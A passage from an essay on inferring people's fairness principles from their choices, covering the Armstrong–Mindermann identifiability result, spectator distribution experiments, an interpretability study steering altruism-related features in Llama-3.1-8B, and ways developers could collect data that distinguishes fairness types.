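People, like models, can calculate badly or hold the wrong principle, and their behavior alone cannot show which. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat behavior as the product of a person's values and the procedure by which she turns them into choices. If the procedure can contain errors, then for any behavior and any set of values, some procedure would produce that behavior from those values.

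Suppose a spectator always divides the money equally. At least three accounts fit.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Equality | She always picks the division she values most |
| Inequality | She always picks the division she values least |
| Nothing in particular | She divides equally out of habit |

The second row is absurd, but it predicts every choice she will ever make as well as the first does. This problem is more serious than those in the investment experiments, where more choices in better-chosen situations could have distinguished between the explanations. Here, even knowing what she would do in every possible situation would not rule out any of the three accounts.

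Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Reversing both her values and her procedure adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the absurd account is nearly as simple as the sensible one. The true account of a real person is probably longer than either, because it has to describe both what she cares about and the particular ways she goes wrong.

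A realistic version of this problem arises in fairness experiments. Cappelen and colleagues concluded from their experiment on limited information that errors in judging performance may explain as much of the disagreement about inequality as differences in fairness ideals do. Because some students had seen the workers' actual performance, the researchers could distinguish strict egalitarians from meritocrats who divided earnings equally by mistake. This requires assuming that students who can see performance don't ignore it too, which is very plausible but not proven by any choice in the data.

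A system that only has to predict how people will divide earnings can treat the mistaken meritocrat and the strict egalitarian alike. The distinction matters if the system divides the money on their behalf and knows exactly how much each worker did. The strict egalitarian would want it to ignore that knowledge, while the meritocrat would be glad to have her mistake corrected. The system can't do what both want unless someone tells it which differences between people count as errors.

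With language models, researchers can also study the internal activity behind a choice, a source of evidence they lack for people. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this activity in Llama-3.1-8B while it played the dictator game. The model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when that one word was changed to "selfish". They identified internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that differed between the two prompts, and then altered those features directly.

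Altering the features changed how much the model gave, and the same intervention also worked in other games. In a trust game, it raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the endowment, and the opposite intervention lowered it to 2.8%. This is good evidence that the model doesn't have a separate habit for each game. It doesn't show that the model values fairness, because calling one of these features "fairness" is an interpretation based partly on the words the feature makes more likely. The money was also a windfall, so even if the model had a clear fairness ideal, its choices couldn't have shown which one.

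### What would help

Developers could avoid some of these problems by varying the source of inequality and recording it. In the study of Norwegian 15-year-olds, each spectator saw one worker who had earned three times as much as a less productive one, and could either equalize their earnings or leave them alone. Strict egalitarians would equalize, but meritocrats and libertarians would both leave the earnings alone, so even a large dataset of such choices would not show which of the two principles a person held. Adding cases in which a lottery set the earnings would make it possible to distinguish them.

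Outside the laboratory, a system often won't know the source of an inequality and will have to rely on what people believe about it. In draft results from the 60-country study, Almås and colleagues found that these beliefs were uncorrelated with people's fairness principles, so developers would have to ask about both.

Using spectators instead of stakeholders removes the temptation to vote for one's own income, and Han and colleagues also recommend testing language models against impartial observers. But spectators still disagree with one another, so the problem of pooling their choices remains. A system trained on those choices would also learn from the spectators' reluctance to interfere and from the layout of the screen. If developers had collected training data with Telle and Tjøtta's two versions, the one with the extra question would have produced a system that left the winner with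 everything three times as often as the other. The choices themselves don't show which version distorts people's views, so someone would have to decide.

A separate model for each type would show the disagreement. The system could report that 63% of people would give the lottery loser $3 and 37% would give her nothing, instead of giving her $1.90. This needs several choices from each person, and it doesn't settle what the system should do when it has to decide. If it picked a type at random in proportion to the shares, every decision would seem exactly right to someone, but it would sometimes treat two losers in identical situations differently, which few people of any type would consider fair.

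The types may not be stable either. The review by Almås and colleagues describes evidence that people who had been unemployed were less willing to let others keep what they had earned, and that people who had lost a tournament later gave more to other losers. In an American trial that randomly assigned children to preschool or a control group, the preschool group was more egalitarian more than two years after the program. A system trained on one year's choices could gradually stop representing the people who made them, especially after a recession.

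Asking people for their reasons addresses the problem of errors most directly. A spectator who writes that both workers probably did equally well is likely to be a meritocrat, while one who writes that everybody needs the money is unlikely to be one. Han and colleagues similarly want models to output the fairness criterion they applied along with their recommendation.

But stated reasons can mislead. People may invent them after choosing, and a language model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, giving a reason is just more behavior, so treating it as evidence of values means assuming that people are usually sincere and understand their own motives. That seems a reasonable starting assumption, and researchers can partly test it. Someone who says she divided lottery money equally because nobody had earned it should leave a larger share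 with a worker who earned the money. If she divides equally again, her reason was wrong or incomplete, and a system that learned only from her words would have inferred her principle incorrectly.
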